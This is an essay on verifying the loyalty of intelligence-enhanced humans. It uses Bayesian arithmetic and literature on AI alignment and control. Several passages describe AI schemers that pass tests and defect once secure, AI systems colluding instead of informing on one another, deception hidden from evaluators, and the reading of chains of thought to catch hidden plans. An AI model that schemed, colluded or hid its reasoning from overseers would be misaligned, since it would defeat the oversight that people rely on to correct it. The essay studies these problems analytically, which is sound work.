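# Verifying the trustworthiness of people much smarter than their evaluators

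## What it takes to verify someone smarter than you

Human intelligence enhancement (or amplification) means raising someone's intelligence well above the level it would otherwise have reached. Its advocates, who also use the term "amplification", distinguish strong from weak versions by the size of the gain. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) uses "strong" for gains of roughly 30 or 50 IQ points (two to a little over three standard deviations), which would turn an average person into a genius or a genius into one of the best minds in the world. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems that are mentally rather than physically or financially hard, and in practice as whatever IQ tests can measure. This excludes kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, so enhancement in this sense need not make a person nicer.

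Much of the recent interest comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI, argues that making such an AI safe is probably possible in principle, that today's researchers are probably not up to it, and that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets a higher target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he estimates at one person in a trillion, meaning nobody now alive.

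People much smarter than those evaluating them would work on matters of enormous consequence, and few others could check their reasoning. The evaluator, a person or a body, would have to decide whether to trust them with the work. Benson-Tilsen lists this among the ways intelligence enhancement could go wrong, since society would tend to be worse at noticing when an enhanced person is mistaken, overconfident or lying. He says he does not believe all the possibilities he lists. As far as anyone knows, no strongly enhanced adult exists yet, so nobody can test this by observation.

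### The routes to enhancement

Parents can already buy embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs, a laboratory reads the embryos' DNA, and the parents choose one using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, sells predictions of intelligence, height, eye colour and disease risk, as CBS News reports in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*; one customer paid about $10,000. Screening doesn't change any genes, so parents can only pick the best of the embryos they have, and the predictable differences among a handful of siblings will be nowhere near 50 IQ points.

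Building a genome would remove that limit, and Benson-Tilsen's case for it rests on a short calculation. Existing polygenic scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in measured IQ, so they correlate with IQ at about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12), which he rounds down to one third. If a cell's score were ten standard deviations above average, through editing or repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory, the expected gain in IQ would be ten times one third, or 3.3 standard deviations, which is about 50 points. This assumes that effects measured within the ordinary human range keep adding up far outside it, which nobody has tested. He thinks the main obstacle, once the genome is built, is giving the cell the right epigenomic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Without it, the embryo will not develop normally.

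The companies that edit embryos today aim to prevent inherited disease. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (NPR, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics in New York is testing its editing molecules on cells in the laboratory. US law forbids making babies from edited embryos, and *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the laws of about 70 countries do too. It also describes two new studies in which scientists changed the DNA of early human embryos more precisely than older tools could. A large gain in IQ would require installing many small variants, which is much harder than correcting one harmful mutation.

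Other routes start with an adult. Scientists might one day edit the genes in a grown person's brain cells, but Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates a maximum gain of two or three standard deviations, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active by adulthood and the periods for some kinds of learning have ended. Brain interfaces would use electrodes to link distant regions of one brain, or the brains of two people. He guesses that a major effect would require more than a million connections. Present implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and the electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain, simulate it on a computer and then improve the software. He thinks the danger of "value drift", a humanlike mind with distorted or alien values, is much higher here than on any other route, partly because the deep brain structures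 most involved in values are also the hardest to model accurately. Most of these numbers are one advocate's guesses, and he labels his summary table as made up.

Whether a person was enhanced as an adult or as an embryo matters a good deal to an evaluator. An adult chose the procedure, and colleagues, creditors and former spouses know what that person did with ordinary abilities. But their knowledge predates the procedure, which altered the brain. A person enhanced as an embryo has no earlier self to compare, but parents, teachers and friends can watch the child for twenty years, and the child's values and intellect develop together, as they do in other people. Benson-Tilsen worries that parents who are among the first to choose enhancement for their children may be unusually ready to break norms and unusually inclined to enlist the children in their own causes.

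### Honesty, loyalty and trust

The word "trustworthy" covers several things. Honesty means not trying to make others believe what one thinks is false. Loyalty means continuing to serve the people, institution or principle one has undertaken to serve, even when that requires sacrifice. Sincerity is narrower, since it only requires meaning what one says at the time. A recruit can swear an oath sincerely and break it ten years later, and no test on the day of the oath would have caught a lie, because the recruit wasn't lying. An evaluator wants both honesty and loyalty, as lasting traits and not only as current behaviour.

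The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives two clear conditions for being trustworthy, that the person is competent to do what others trust them to do and that they are willing to do it. With an enhanced person, competence is the lesser worry. It is also fairly easy to check, because people can verify a proof or see that a drug works even if they could never have produced either. Willingness leaves no such product to check, and a mistake about it does more damage the more competent the person is.

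Trust also differs from reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that to trust people is to rely on their good will, whereas one can rely on people without trusting them by counting on their habits, fear or greed. Kant's neighbours, who are said to have set their day by his walks, relied on him as they would on a clock. If he had slept in, they would have had reason to be disappointed but not to feel let down. Similarly, shoppers may keep buying food after a poisoning scare because they count on security guards to frighten off poisoners, without trusting anybody. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but not expected ill will.

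Baier points out that when we trust someone with a thing we value, we normally give them discretion over how to look after it, and they can fail us by taking on too much. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter means well but has still acted in an untrustworthy way. An enhanced researcher who can see much further than her employers will find many things outside her remit that she would like to change. Yet her discretion is the reason to hire her, since she would add little if she could do only what her employers already understand. Close supervision reduces the risk, but past some threshold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more one monitors and constrains a person, the less one is trusting them.

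Verification is a middle ground between blind trust and total supervision. It means gathering evidence that would probably have looked different if the person were not trustworthy. Most of the difficulty is in finding evidence that meets this condition.

### The heir who must hire an adult

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, illustrates the difficulty with a story. It is an analogy for a problem with AI models, but all its characters are human. An eight-year-old with no trusted adult to turn to inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it, invest the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, including when to see the dentist. With no résumés or references, the child has to judge applicants by whatever interview or work trial an eight-year-old can think up. Because the fortune is so large, many people apply. Some are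 saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

The child could ask each applicant to explain a strategy and pick the one that makes most sense, but an eight-year-old cannot tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. Choosing the adult whose decisions come closest to the child's own would find either someone who will run the company as an eight-year-old would or a schemer who is pretending to. The child could also give several adults a trial in charge, with safeguards so that none can seize control, and keep the one under whom things seemed to go best. But a sycophant would do well in such a trial, and so would a schemer who plans to change course once the job is secure.

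Holden Karnofsky, whose blog first published the story, retells it in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* and names two of the traps. The Lance Armstrong problem is that behaving well and appearing to behave well are hard to tell apart. Armstrong seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he had an unusually sophisticated operation for hiding his own. The King Lear problem is that how people behave while you have power over them is a poor guide to how they will behave once they have power over you.

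Cotra calls her analogy imperfect, and it overstates the difficulty of evaluating enhanced people. The eight-year-old is less clever than the applicants and also knows nothing about contracts, accounts or scams. A committee of adults evaluating someone 50 IQ points above them would know about all three, and could call a former employer. But the committee, like the child, judges mostly by outward behaviour, and untrustworthy applicants know what good behaviour looks like.

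### When a test carries information

If a disloyal candidate knows exactly what a loyal person would do, can do it, and can tell when someone may be watching, they will behave like a loyal person in every test. They will give the loyal answer in the interview, turn down the bribe in the sting operation and work as many hours in the trial as a loyal person would. The evaluator therefore cannot tell from the results whether they have hired a loyal person or a disloyal one. Karnofsky similarly argues that, on any easy measurement, AI systems that do not deceive probably look like systems that deceive well enough to hide all the evidence.

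Greater intelligence helps an imitator work out what the evaluator hopes to see and which temptations are staged. It does less to reduce what the imitator gives up by acting loyally, because a brilliant thief who returns a fortune loses as much money as a dull one. A test is therefore useful only to the extent that passing it is harder for the disloyal than for the loyal, or requires them to give up more. Even a test that demands a large sacrifice has limits, since a patient schemer can accept the loss in order to gain more later. It is some comfort that the imitator does the loyal person's work for as long as the imitation lasts. The danger comes when the imitator stands to gain more by dropping the act.

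Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a given test is worth. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

odds of loyalty after a pass = odds of loyalty before × (chance that a loyal person passes ÷ chance that a disloyal person passes)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 99% of candidates are loyal, so the odds of loyalty before the test are 99 to 1, and loyal people pass 95% of the time. If disloyal people pass only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 5 = 19. Passing then raises the odds to 1,881 to 1, which is 99.95% confidence that the person is loyal. The table repeats this calculation for better imitators.

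| Share of disloyal people who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Disloyal people who get through, per 10,000 candidates | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 5 of 100 | 99.95% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 60 of 100 | 99.4% |
| 94% | 1.01 | 94 of 100 | 99.01% |

When 94% of disloyal candidates pass, passing the test lowers the estimated chance that a candidate is disloyal by only a hundredth of a percentage point. In every row, the test also turns away 495 of the 9,900 loyal candidates, because one in twenty of them fails regardless of how many disloyal candidates pass. Even in the top row, only 95 of the 590 candidates who fail are disloyal, about one in six, and in the bottom row only 6 of 501 are. The polygraph is the best-known lie-detection instrument, and its place in this table depends on its error rates.

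The confidence figures all look high, but they started at 99%. They also cover only a single appointment, which may be the wrong thing to count. Suppose an institution hires a hundred people who passed, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is disloyal is about 5% if the disloyal pass 5% of the time, 47% if they pass 60% of the time, and 63% if they pass 94% of the time. If one person could steal or ruin what all hundred guard, these figures matter more than the confidence in any one hire. The 99% is also an assumption, since nobody knows the base rate of disloyalty among enhanced people, and a post with great power may attract more schemers than most. If only 90% of candidates are loyal, a test that 60% of the disloyal pass leaves about 93% confidence that someone who passed is loyal.

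Repeating the test helps if the results are independent, so that five passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.58, multiply to a ratio of about 10. But imitators differ in skill, and a skilled one will probably pass again. Suppose that 60% of disloyal people always pass and the other 40% always fail, while loyal people fail at random 5% of the time. The first pass raises confidence in the person's loyalty from 99% to 99.4%, as before. After that, the only disloyal people left are skilled imitators, who never fail, so each further pass is slightly more likely from them than from loyal people. By the tenth pass, confidence has fallen back to 99%. More tests of the same kind therefore add little against a person who is good at passing them. The evaluator needs a different kind of evidence, where the imitator's skill helps less.

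### Where evidence can still come from

Past conduct is the most familiar source of evidence. What someone did years ago, with no reason to expect today's evaluator, is harder to stage than an interview, because they would have had to start staging it back then. The record is especially useful for an enhanced adult, since it includes years when the person could not outthink everyone around them. An enhanced child's record begins with the enhancement. In both cases, the record is weak evidence of how the person would act under temptations they have never faced. It can also look clean for a long time when it isn't, as Armstrong's did.

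Outside facts are those the evaluator can check without the candidate's cooperation, such as bank transfers, travel, testimony from people who owe the candidate nothing, or whether an experiment replicates in another laboratory. To pass these checks, a liar has to tamper with outside evidence as well as control their own behaviour. Karnofsky suggests that the heir could make the applicants criticise one another, then verify only basic factual claims to see who is right. That is much easier for an eight-year-old than judging a business strategy. This method fails if the applicants collude, and Cotra reports that pessimists about AI expect scheming AIs to find it more worthwhile to cooperate with each other than to inform on each other.

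Internal states would be the most direct evidence, if anyone could read them. Karnofsky imagines the heir as a mind-reader and hopes that researchers will learn to inspect an AI model's "digital brain" for beliefs that contradict its statements. He thinks it would probably be much harder for an AI to doctor its own internals than to behave deceptively. Human brains don't allow comparable access, but an emulated brain would run as software, and Benson-Tilsen lists read access to all of its internals among the advantages. Emulation is the route on which he most fears a change of values, but it is also the one on which outsiders could look most closely for such a change.

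Incentives are another sort of evidence, because they bear on what a person will do rather than what the person wants. If someone would gain nothing from betrayal, or would lose more than they gained, an evaluator can predict loyal conduct without knowing their motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Russell Hardin based his account of trustworthiness on this idea, holding that trustworthy people look after others' interests because they have an interest of their own in keeping the relationship going. The encyclopedia objects that this describes only reliability. An employer may treat the women on his staff well purely because he enjoys daydreaming about them, and they would not call him trustworthy if they knew. For someone guarding a laboratory, reliability might be enough. But an evaluator who relies on incentives has to know what the other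 person stands to gain, and a much more intelligent person may see a gain that the evaluator has missed.

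## The view that enhanced people would be trustworthy enough from the start

Before running any test, an evaluator knows that an enhanced person is human, and optimists rely mostly on that fact. In Bayesian terms, they think the prior odds of loyalty are good and that raising someone's intelligence does little to change those odds.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue for this view in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They write that augmented humans pose no major "human alignment" problem, a term adapted from AI research, where alignment means getting a system to want what its makers want it to want. Enhanced people, they argue, would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive already share the basic prosocial motives of the rest of us. They see an enormous gulf in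 motivation between people and AI, even when the AI has learned to sound like a person.

Proponents claim this only for modest enhancement, one or two steps beyond Einstein. The enhanced people's job would be to work out how to build a safe AI with a mind millions of times larger than theirs, so they would not have to keep their own characters intact while growing to that size. Part of the dispute with critics is about this limit. Beren Millidge's reply, *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), considers people with IQs of 300 or more.

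Soares and Yudkowsky also hope that a little more intelligence would stop researchers from deceiving themselves. Alchemists sincerely believed they were close to making gold, and scientists still cling to pet theories. An enhanced researcher might notice when she was rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. This would protect an evaluator against an honest researcher who wrongly believes a design is safe, but not against one who knows it is unsafe and says it is safe.

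Soares and Yudkowsky attach three conditions to this view. The recruits must start out visibly altruistic and charitable, their intelligence must rise only slowly, and they must work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. Any group has principal-agent problems, in which people hired to act for others pursue their own interests. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that these problems matter far more in a group building superintelligence. They call worry about a power grab "entirely reasonable" and say only that the problems look tractable.

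How trustworthy enhanced people need to be depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that if companies keep building AI as they do now, everyone will die. On that view, a team of enhanced researchers with a one-in-five chance of betraying everybody is still worth the risk. Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous should demand much better odds from the team, so two people can agree on all the facts about enhanced humans and still disagree about whether to trust them.

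### Human motives by default

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more guarded version of the argument. He defines "enhanced human labor" as human work of significantly higher quality than any available now, and says its distinguishing feature is that it "inherits human motivations by default". In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he treats such labor as a fallback in case ordinary researchers can neither make superintelligence safe themselves nor build trustworthy AI researchers to help them. Building those AI researchers probably requires some success at giving machines human-like values, whereas enhanced people might have such values without anyone having to engineer them.

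The claim that enhanced people would be trustworthy "by default" is partly true by definition. If a brain emulation fails to preserve human motives, Carlsmith counts it as AI labour instead of enhanced human labour. He also says that other interventions become much less useful if they warp a person's values too much. This is a sensible way to sort the cases, but it leaves open how often a real procedure would preserve human motives.

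Carlsmith also doubts that human motives are enough to make people safe. He thinks people are comfortable living among other people largely because society limits what any one of them can do. He sees no record of humans routinely turning down a real chance to take over that was likely to succeed. If enhanced people had the opportunities to take over that worry him in the case of advanced AI, he would not assume they were safe. He adds that humans may be reasonably nice but are not especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down. An enhanced researcher could be kind and still refuse to stop when told to.

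### Choosing the people first

Soares and Yudkowsky ask for altruists, which implies that they don't think having a human brain is enough to make an enhanced person trustworthy. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that some very smart people are very altruistic, and that humans "seem to have a chance" of telling who is actually kind from who is somewhat sociopathic. This is a modest claim, and any support for it comes from people judging others of roughly their own ability. An evaluator who wants to rely on it should therefore judge people before they are enhanced.

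*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about enhancing adults through brain-computer interfaces, proposes more detailed criteria: a long prosocial career, a talent for introspection and good reports from close friends and relatives. Software that reads facial movements might one day add evidence of empathy, though current models aren't good at this. A commenter would add a record of keeping promises even when that required sacrifice.

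Thirty years of badly paid work in a hospice is a large sacrifice and, like any record that goes back decades, hard to fake. Relatives have seen the candidate tired, angry and with no one to impress. However, this evidence gets weaker once the selection criteria are public. A twenty-year-old who wants to be enhanced at fifty would then know which career to choose, and relatives would know how much a good report would help. The first recruits would be the easiest to judge because their records would predate the criteria.

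Benson-Tilsen suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that adults who enhance themselves may also be unusually reckless, selfish or overconfident, because cautious people would stay away. Nobody has data on this. If he is right, the vetters would have to select strictly just to find people of average trustworthiness.

The LessWrong contributor suggests two further safeguards. One is to enhance several people together, since a single superintelligent human might go in some strange direction because of personal quirks or loneliness. The other is introspection, since people can notice their own values shifting and resist the change, and the contributor expects them to get better at this as they get smarter.

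The post itself describes a case that counts against this view, in which doctors gave a patient with epilepsy a deep-brain electrode that happened to stimulate an erotic circuit, and she pressed the button until she was neglecting all her obligations. She could presumably feel what was happening to her, but that didn't help. The contributor thinks most traps of this kind are disabling and so less dangerous to other people, and worries more about the ones that leave a person fully capable, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders. Those would also be harder for an evaluator to notice. Anyone could see that the patient had stopped doing what she used to do, but a researcher who had come to care a little less about strangers would still arrive on time and do excellent work. The contributor admits to having no tools for changes that are hard to predict, and concedes that after all the selection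 one is "still trusting someone to be Good".

### Raising them in steps

Slow enhancement makes people easier to verify only if somebody examines them between increases and can stop the process. Soares and Yudkowsky don't say who that would be. The nearest published answer is in the same comment on the LessWrong post, which concerns how any mind might safely improve itself. The commenter suggests changing small parts one at a time and keeping an earlier version of the mind to analyse the new one and undo the change if necessary. An uploaded mind could do this by copying itself. A person with a living brain cannot, so other people would have to analyse each change and undo it if necessary.

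Combining these ideas gives a procedure that none of these writers sets out in full:

1. Vetters choose a few dozen adults whose abilities are still comparable to their own, using the kind of evidence described above.
2. Doctors raise the intelligence of a first group by a small amount, and the other recruits stay as they are for now.
3. For a year or more, the waiting recruits and the first group's old friends watch for changes, while the institution keeps the first group away from anything dangerous.
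4. If nothing has gone wrong, doctors take a second group one step higher. The first group, now the people closest to them in ability, judges them in turn, and the process repeats.

The ideas of recruiting altruistic people and going slowly come from Soares and Yudkowsky, and the idea of using groups comes from the LessWrong post. The waiting period and the rule that each group judges the next are inferences.

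The procedure would keep evaluators close in intelligence to the people they evaluate. Two people picked at random differ by about 17 IQ points on average. If the institution divided a gain of 50 points into ten steps, each group would judge people only five points above it, a smaller gap than most people deal with every day. Ordinary people still could not judge the tenth group directly. They would trust the first group based on their own evidence, the second based on the first group's judgment, and so on.

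A chain like this can fail at any step. If each step preserves a group's trustworthiness with probability 0.98, given that all the earlier steps did, then ten steps preserve it with probability 0.98^10, or about 0.82. Nobody has measured the 0.98, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Chance that one step preserves trustworthiness | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
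|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Dividing the same gain into smaller steps does not help by itself. If steps half the size are half as risky, the chance of getting through twenty steps at 0.99 each is 0.82, the same as for ten steps at 0.98. Smaller steps help when they let the evaluators notice more. If the previous group catches three out of four failures and the doctors can reverse them, only about 0.5% of steps go wrong unnoticed, and the chance of getting through ten steps rises from 0.82 to about 0.95. Reversal might be possible with an implant that doctors can switch off. It is hard to see how they would reverse edits to the DNA of millions of brain cells. In that case, the institution could only stop promoting the recruit, who would be very clever and possibly hostile, and keep them from doing harm.

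The most serious weakness is gradual drift. Each group compares the next one with itself, and might reasonably let a small change in values pass. After ten small changes in the same direction, the last group's values could be far from anything the original vetters would have accepted. The commenter suggests having a much older version advise a more recent one, which would help because the older version remembers the original standard. In the human case, that means permanently keeping some unenhanced people on the panel. They would be the best judges of how far the values had moved, but also the easiest to fool. The commenter also notes that such checks work much better if the changed mind stays honest with its evaluator, but honesty is one of the things the checks are supposed to establish.

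The groups may also be too friendly to one another. Benson-Tilsen worries that a large early cohort could become a close-knit community whose members make the same mistakes and check each other's flaws less, while the public trusts them too much. But each group would have a selfish reason to be strict with the group above it, since its members would be the first to lose influence if that group were untrustworthy.

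If each step requires a year of observation, ten steps would delay the main research by a decade. Soares and Yudkowsky accept delays of this order. Their plan first requires governments to shut down frontier AI development, and they expect the enhanced researchers to need years or decades. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to rely on a pause that long. He thinks brain emulation is the only form of enhancement that could be fast, because emulated people could run at high speed and in many copies. But copies of one recruit would share any flaw the vetters missed in the original, so they would be poor judges of one another.

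### Candidates nobody can vet beforehand

The procedure assumes adult recruits. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calls germline engineering (making a baby from a cell with a chosen genome) "the way that will work". Nobody could vet people before enhancing them by this method, which he considers the most likely to produce very intelligent people, because a baby has no career or kept promises to examine. A baby also can't consent. Benson-Tilsen responds to the consent problem by suggesting that the genome could also dispose the child to be exceptionally healthy and sane, but that is a prediction about temperament and a poor substitute for a record of conduct.

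This route would be very slow. If each step takes a generation of 25 years, ten steps take 250 years. Two steps of 25 points would take 50 years, but each generation would then judge people 25 points above it.

A partial remedy, also an inference, is to assess enhanced people while they are children and their parents and teachers can still out-think them. Under the old definition of IQ, mental age divided by actual age times 100, a seven-year-old with an IQ of 150 reasons like a child of ten and a half, and most adults can see through a ten-year-old's lies. But the evaluator wants to know about the adult, and what parents and teachers learned about the child might no longer be true.

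Selecting for virtue also requires someone to control who gets enhanced. Benson-Tilsen thinks restricted access is "largely infeasible" and ethically very fraught. He sees a moral reason to share the technology and also a political one, because keeping it from people would justifiably cause a great deal of conflict. Both reasons are stronger when the technology is used on embryos. Parents already use embryo screening to lower their children's risk of disease, so the public has a strong claim to equal access once the expensive early stages are over. He therefore assumes that anyone can have the technology, and refuses to defend enhancement by arguing that only good people will get it.

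*HIA and X-risk part 1* adds that restricting access could itself be dangerous. If only a few people have an empowering technology, a minority with bad aims might capture it, or having it might corrupt the people with access. If everybody has it, the moral majority also becomes more capable and can keep anyone who goes astray in check.

Even if enhancement were open to everyone, an institution could still choose which enhanced adults to admit to its laboratory, but it would be choosing after they had become hard to judge. If Benson-Tilsen is right about the majority, open access would also let the institution call on enhanced outsiders who have no stake in the result and could question a candidate as equals. In the early years there would be few of these outsiders, and many would probably know the candidate.

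## The view that enhanced people would be harder to verify than AI

The AI researcher Beren Millidge starts from the same fact as the optimists, that an enhanced person is human, and counts it against the plan. His essay of 30 November 2025 concerns a "biosingularity", in which laboratories would make embryos in huge numbers, select or edit them for intelligence and grow them in artificial wombs, until enhanced people drove most of science and the economy. He guesses at a cost of about $100,000 per person. A trillion dollars a year, which he takes as the scale of spending on AI data centres, would then pay for ten million people a year, about as many as China's annual births. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

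1. A society that produced such people would soon depend on their decisions, so it would need their values to match its own.
2. Human beings have selfish drives, some of them scheme, and power tends to corrupt them.
3. Evaluators have much less access to a person than to an AI model, and much less control.
4. Experiments on people take about twenty years each.
5. If evaluators found that an enhanced person was dangerous, they would have no acceptable remedy.
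6. Therefore, making enhanced people trustworthy is harder than making AI trustworthy, and a society that fails with AI has no hope with them.

Premise 2 supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Millidge points out that clever sociopaths, and ordinary people in some circumstances, carry out complicated betrayals and behave well in tests only because they know they are being tested. So no enhanced person's loyalty could be certain, but 99% of them could still be loyal. The premise favours AI only if AI models would scheme less often than people do, and Millidge gives no figures for how often either would.

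### What evaluators can do to a model but not to a person

Millidge gives six differences in support of premise 3. Engineers choose an AI model's learning algorithm, rewards and training data, so they know in outline how its values formed. He also expects them to know roughly where in the model to look for those values. Nobody understands the brain that well. A laboratory that controls only the genome has an even harder task, because it must predict how a great many genetic differences will affect character.

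For an evaluator, the most important difference between AI models and people is how easily their thoughts can be read. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. Millidge thinks that if future models reason in strings of numbers instead, researchers could still decode them, for example by giving the numbers to a copy of the model and asking what they mean. Researchers can read a model's reasoning without the model detecting it, whereas a person always notices a brain scanner, and present scans recover only simple decisions, images and words. How reliably researchers can read AI models is disputed.

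Developers also control what a model experiences. They can keep it in a simulated world for as long as a test requires, whereas children find things out for themselves and often learn the opposite of a lesson because they recognise it as propaganda. Developers can pause a model, return to a saved version, or start several copies from the same point and treat each one differently. If they dislike a behaviour, they can train the model out of it or try to edit the part responsible. Nobody can return a brain to an earlier state, and artificially stimulating its reward system would be a much cruder form of training. A company with one trustworthy model can copy it exactly, but even clones brought up alike would differ, so evaluators would have to judge each enhanced person separately.

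Most of these differences come from biology and would disappear for an emulated mind. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) suggests that testers could learn where copies' loyalties lie by giving them exhaustive psychological tests, putting them in staged situations, and observing their software directly. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this suggestion in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias.

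### Slow experiments and a long warning

An experiment on an enhanced child would take about twenty years because the child has to grow up. Millidge adds that such experiments raise basic ethical questions, so researchers would mostly have to use genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a given trait. Researchers can learn little about extreme cases from these studies because few people with extreme traits exist. To study honesty this way, they must also first measure it in a large number of people. If they use a questionnaire that liars can fake, they may end up selecting embryos for skill at answering questionnaires instead of honesty.

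The twenty years it takes to raise a generation is less of an obstacle if the aim is only to compare methods, because a laboratory could raise many groups of children at once. But it would still have to wait for each generation to grow up before using what it learned to design the next.

Millidge grants enhanced people one advantage, which is that their slow arrival leaves time to prepare. He expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years and the first children to need another 20 before they contribute much, which puts the biosingularity at least 40 or 50 years away. In that time, scientists might learn to read brains better and to connect genes and upbringing with conduct. People would also have ten to twenty years after the first cohort's birth to watch how the children behaved. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant guesses that with $200 million to $1 billion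 the laboratory work might take only five or ten years. The first enhanced adults would then arrive within about 30 years.

Millidge doubts that better neuroscience would help for long. Scientists who could read, save and edit a brain could probably also emulate one, and engineers who fully understood its algorithms could build an AI from them, so nobody would need to wait for enhanced children to grow up. This is a good argument about the complete set of tools, but an evaluator might need only a few of them. A reliable way to tell whether someone was hiding a plan would be valuable long before anyone could emulate a brain.

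### What to do with someone who fails

In a footnote, Millidge imagines that a tenth of the enhanced people turn out to be highly capable sociopaths plotting to take over. Society could execute them, imprison them for life or try some kind of remedial brainwashing, and he thinks such measures would quickly lead to dystopia. Developers who found the same fault in an AI model would switch it off, restore an earlier version or retrain it, and most people would not object.

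Errors in the test make the problem worse. Suppose that ten million people are tested each year and one million of them are dangerous. If 60% of the dangerous people pass and 5% of the loyal people fail by accident, then 400,000 dangerous people and 450,000 loyal ones fail, so more than half of those facing prison are innocent. Harsh penalties also make the test less informative, because candidates with doubts about the institution have much more reason to hide them if admitting them leads to prison than if it only leads to a different job.

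The lack of a remedy is partly a moral problem, which better technology would not solve. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulated human mind whose makers have all the technical powers that evaluators of living people lack. They trick her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she would do. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, they delete the belief. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma has the mental abilities of a normal adult and that this treatment would plausibly wrong her as it would wrong any of us.

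Bradley and Saad also reject the defence that her makers are protecting humanity. They compare destroying her to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could, if misused, cause a catastrophe. An enhanced researcher who has failed a loyalty test but done nothing wrong would be in nearly the same position as those scientists. Even the tests are morally doubtful, since Bradley and Saad count deception and secret surveillance among the wrongs. They extend the worry to advanced AI systems if there is a real chance that those systems have interests of their own. Millidge wonders in passing whether people are wrong to be so untroubled about switching AI models off. If they are, the remedies for AI also become harder to justify, and the gap between AI and people narrows only because AI becomes harder to deal with.

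An institution can take the milder step of not hiring the person. This doesn't require proof of a crime, and a loyal candidate rejected by mistake loses a job rather than their freedom. Refusing to hire may be enough while enhanced people are few and one laboratory holds everything dangerous. It would not be enough in Millidge's scenario, where hundreds of thousands of brilliant people would be rejected every year and could work elsewhere.

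### Institutions built for ordinary people

In his list of possible objections in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen compares enhanced people with ordinary people instead of with AI. He suggests that society would regulate enhanced people less well because they would be "out of distribution", a machine learning term for cases unlike those a system has learned from. Institutions might fail to catch their lies and mistakes, understand what they were doing, teach them ethics, offer them friends and suitable careers, or carry out a punishment. Enhanced people might also be unconvinced by the usual arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, or think the world so badly run that it urgently needed a reckless shake-up.

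Benson-Tilsen supports enhancement and collects these objections to test his own view. He does not believe all of them, but he admits that some give him pause. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he says he will probably keep working on enhancement. In a later post, *New cause area*, he says he thinks enhancement helps reduce existential risk but is not sure.

One of his reasons is the reversal test, in which we ask whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger. Anyone who thinks it would not, but also opposes making people more intelligent, has to believe that the present level happens to be the best one. He suggests that his opponents could reply that institutions have adapted to people as they are now. This reply has some force for vetting, because investigators learned their work by vetting people of roughly ordinary ability.

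Benson-Tilsen often answers objections by saying that solving the problem would take more brainpower. In vetting, the enhanced people being checked would also be the best able to improve the checks. They could still help if ordinary people could confirm that a new check worked, for instance by trying it on volunteers whose secrets were already known.

Nothing on his list is a reason to prefer AI. An AI model much smarter than its evaluators would also be unlike anything they had regulated before, and it might lie to them just as well.

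### Verifying a person and shaping one

Millidge's argument covers both shaping people to be trustworthy and verifying that they are, but an institution choosing among existing adults mainly needs to verify. The table separates these two uses for each kind of access he describes.

| What evaluators can do with an AI model | Use in verifying | Use in shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its design | Suggests where to look for its values | Helps predict what training will produce |
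| Read its thoughts | May reveal a hidden plan | Shows which thoughts to train away |
| Control its experience | Allows realistic staged tests | Determines what it learns from |
| Pause and copy it | Allows many tests from the same starting point | Allows a fresh start when training goes wrong |
| Edit it directly | Little | Removes unwanted traits |
| Run identical copies | One examination covers all of them | One success is enough |

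The entries about verifying would by themselves give Millidge a good case that people are harder to examine than AI, because an evaluator who can read thoughts and repeat every test has better evidence than one who can only interview. But his conclusion that people are harder to make trustworthy also depends on the entries about shaping, and on how people turn out when nobody edits them. Most children grow up to be decent neighbours, even though their parents cannot restore an earlier version of them.

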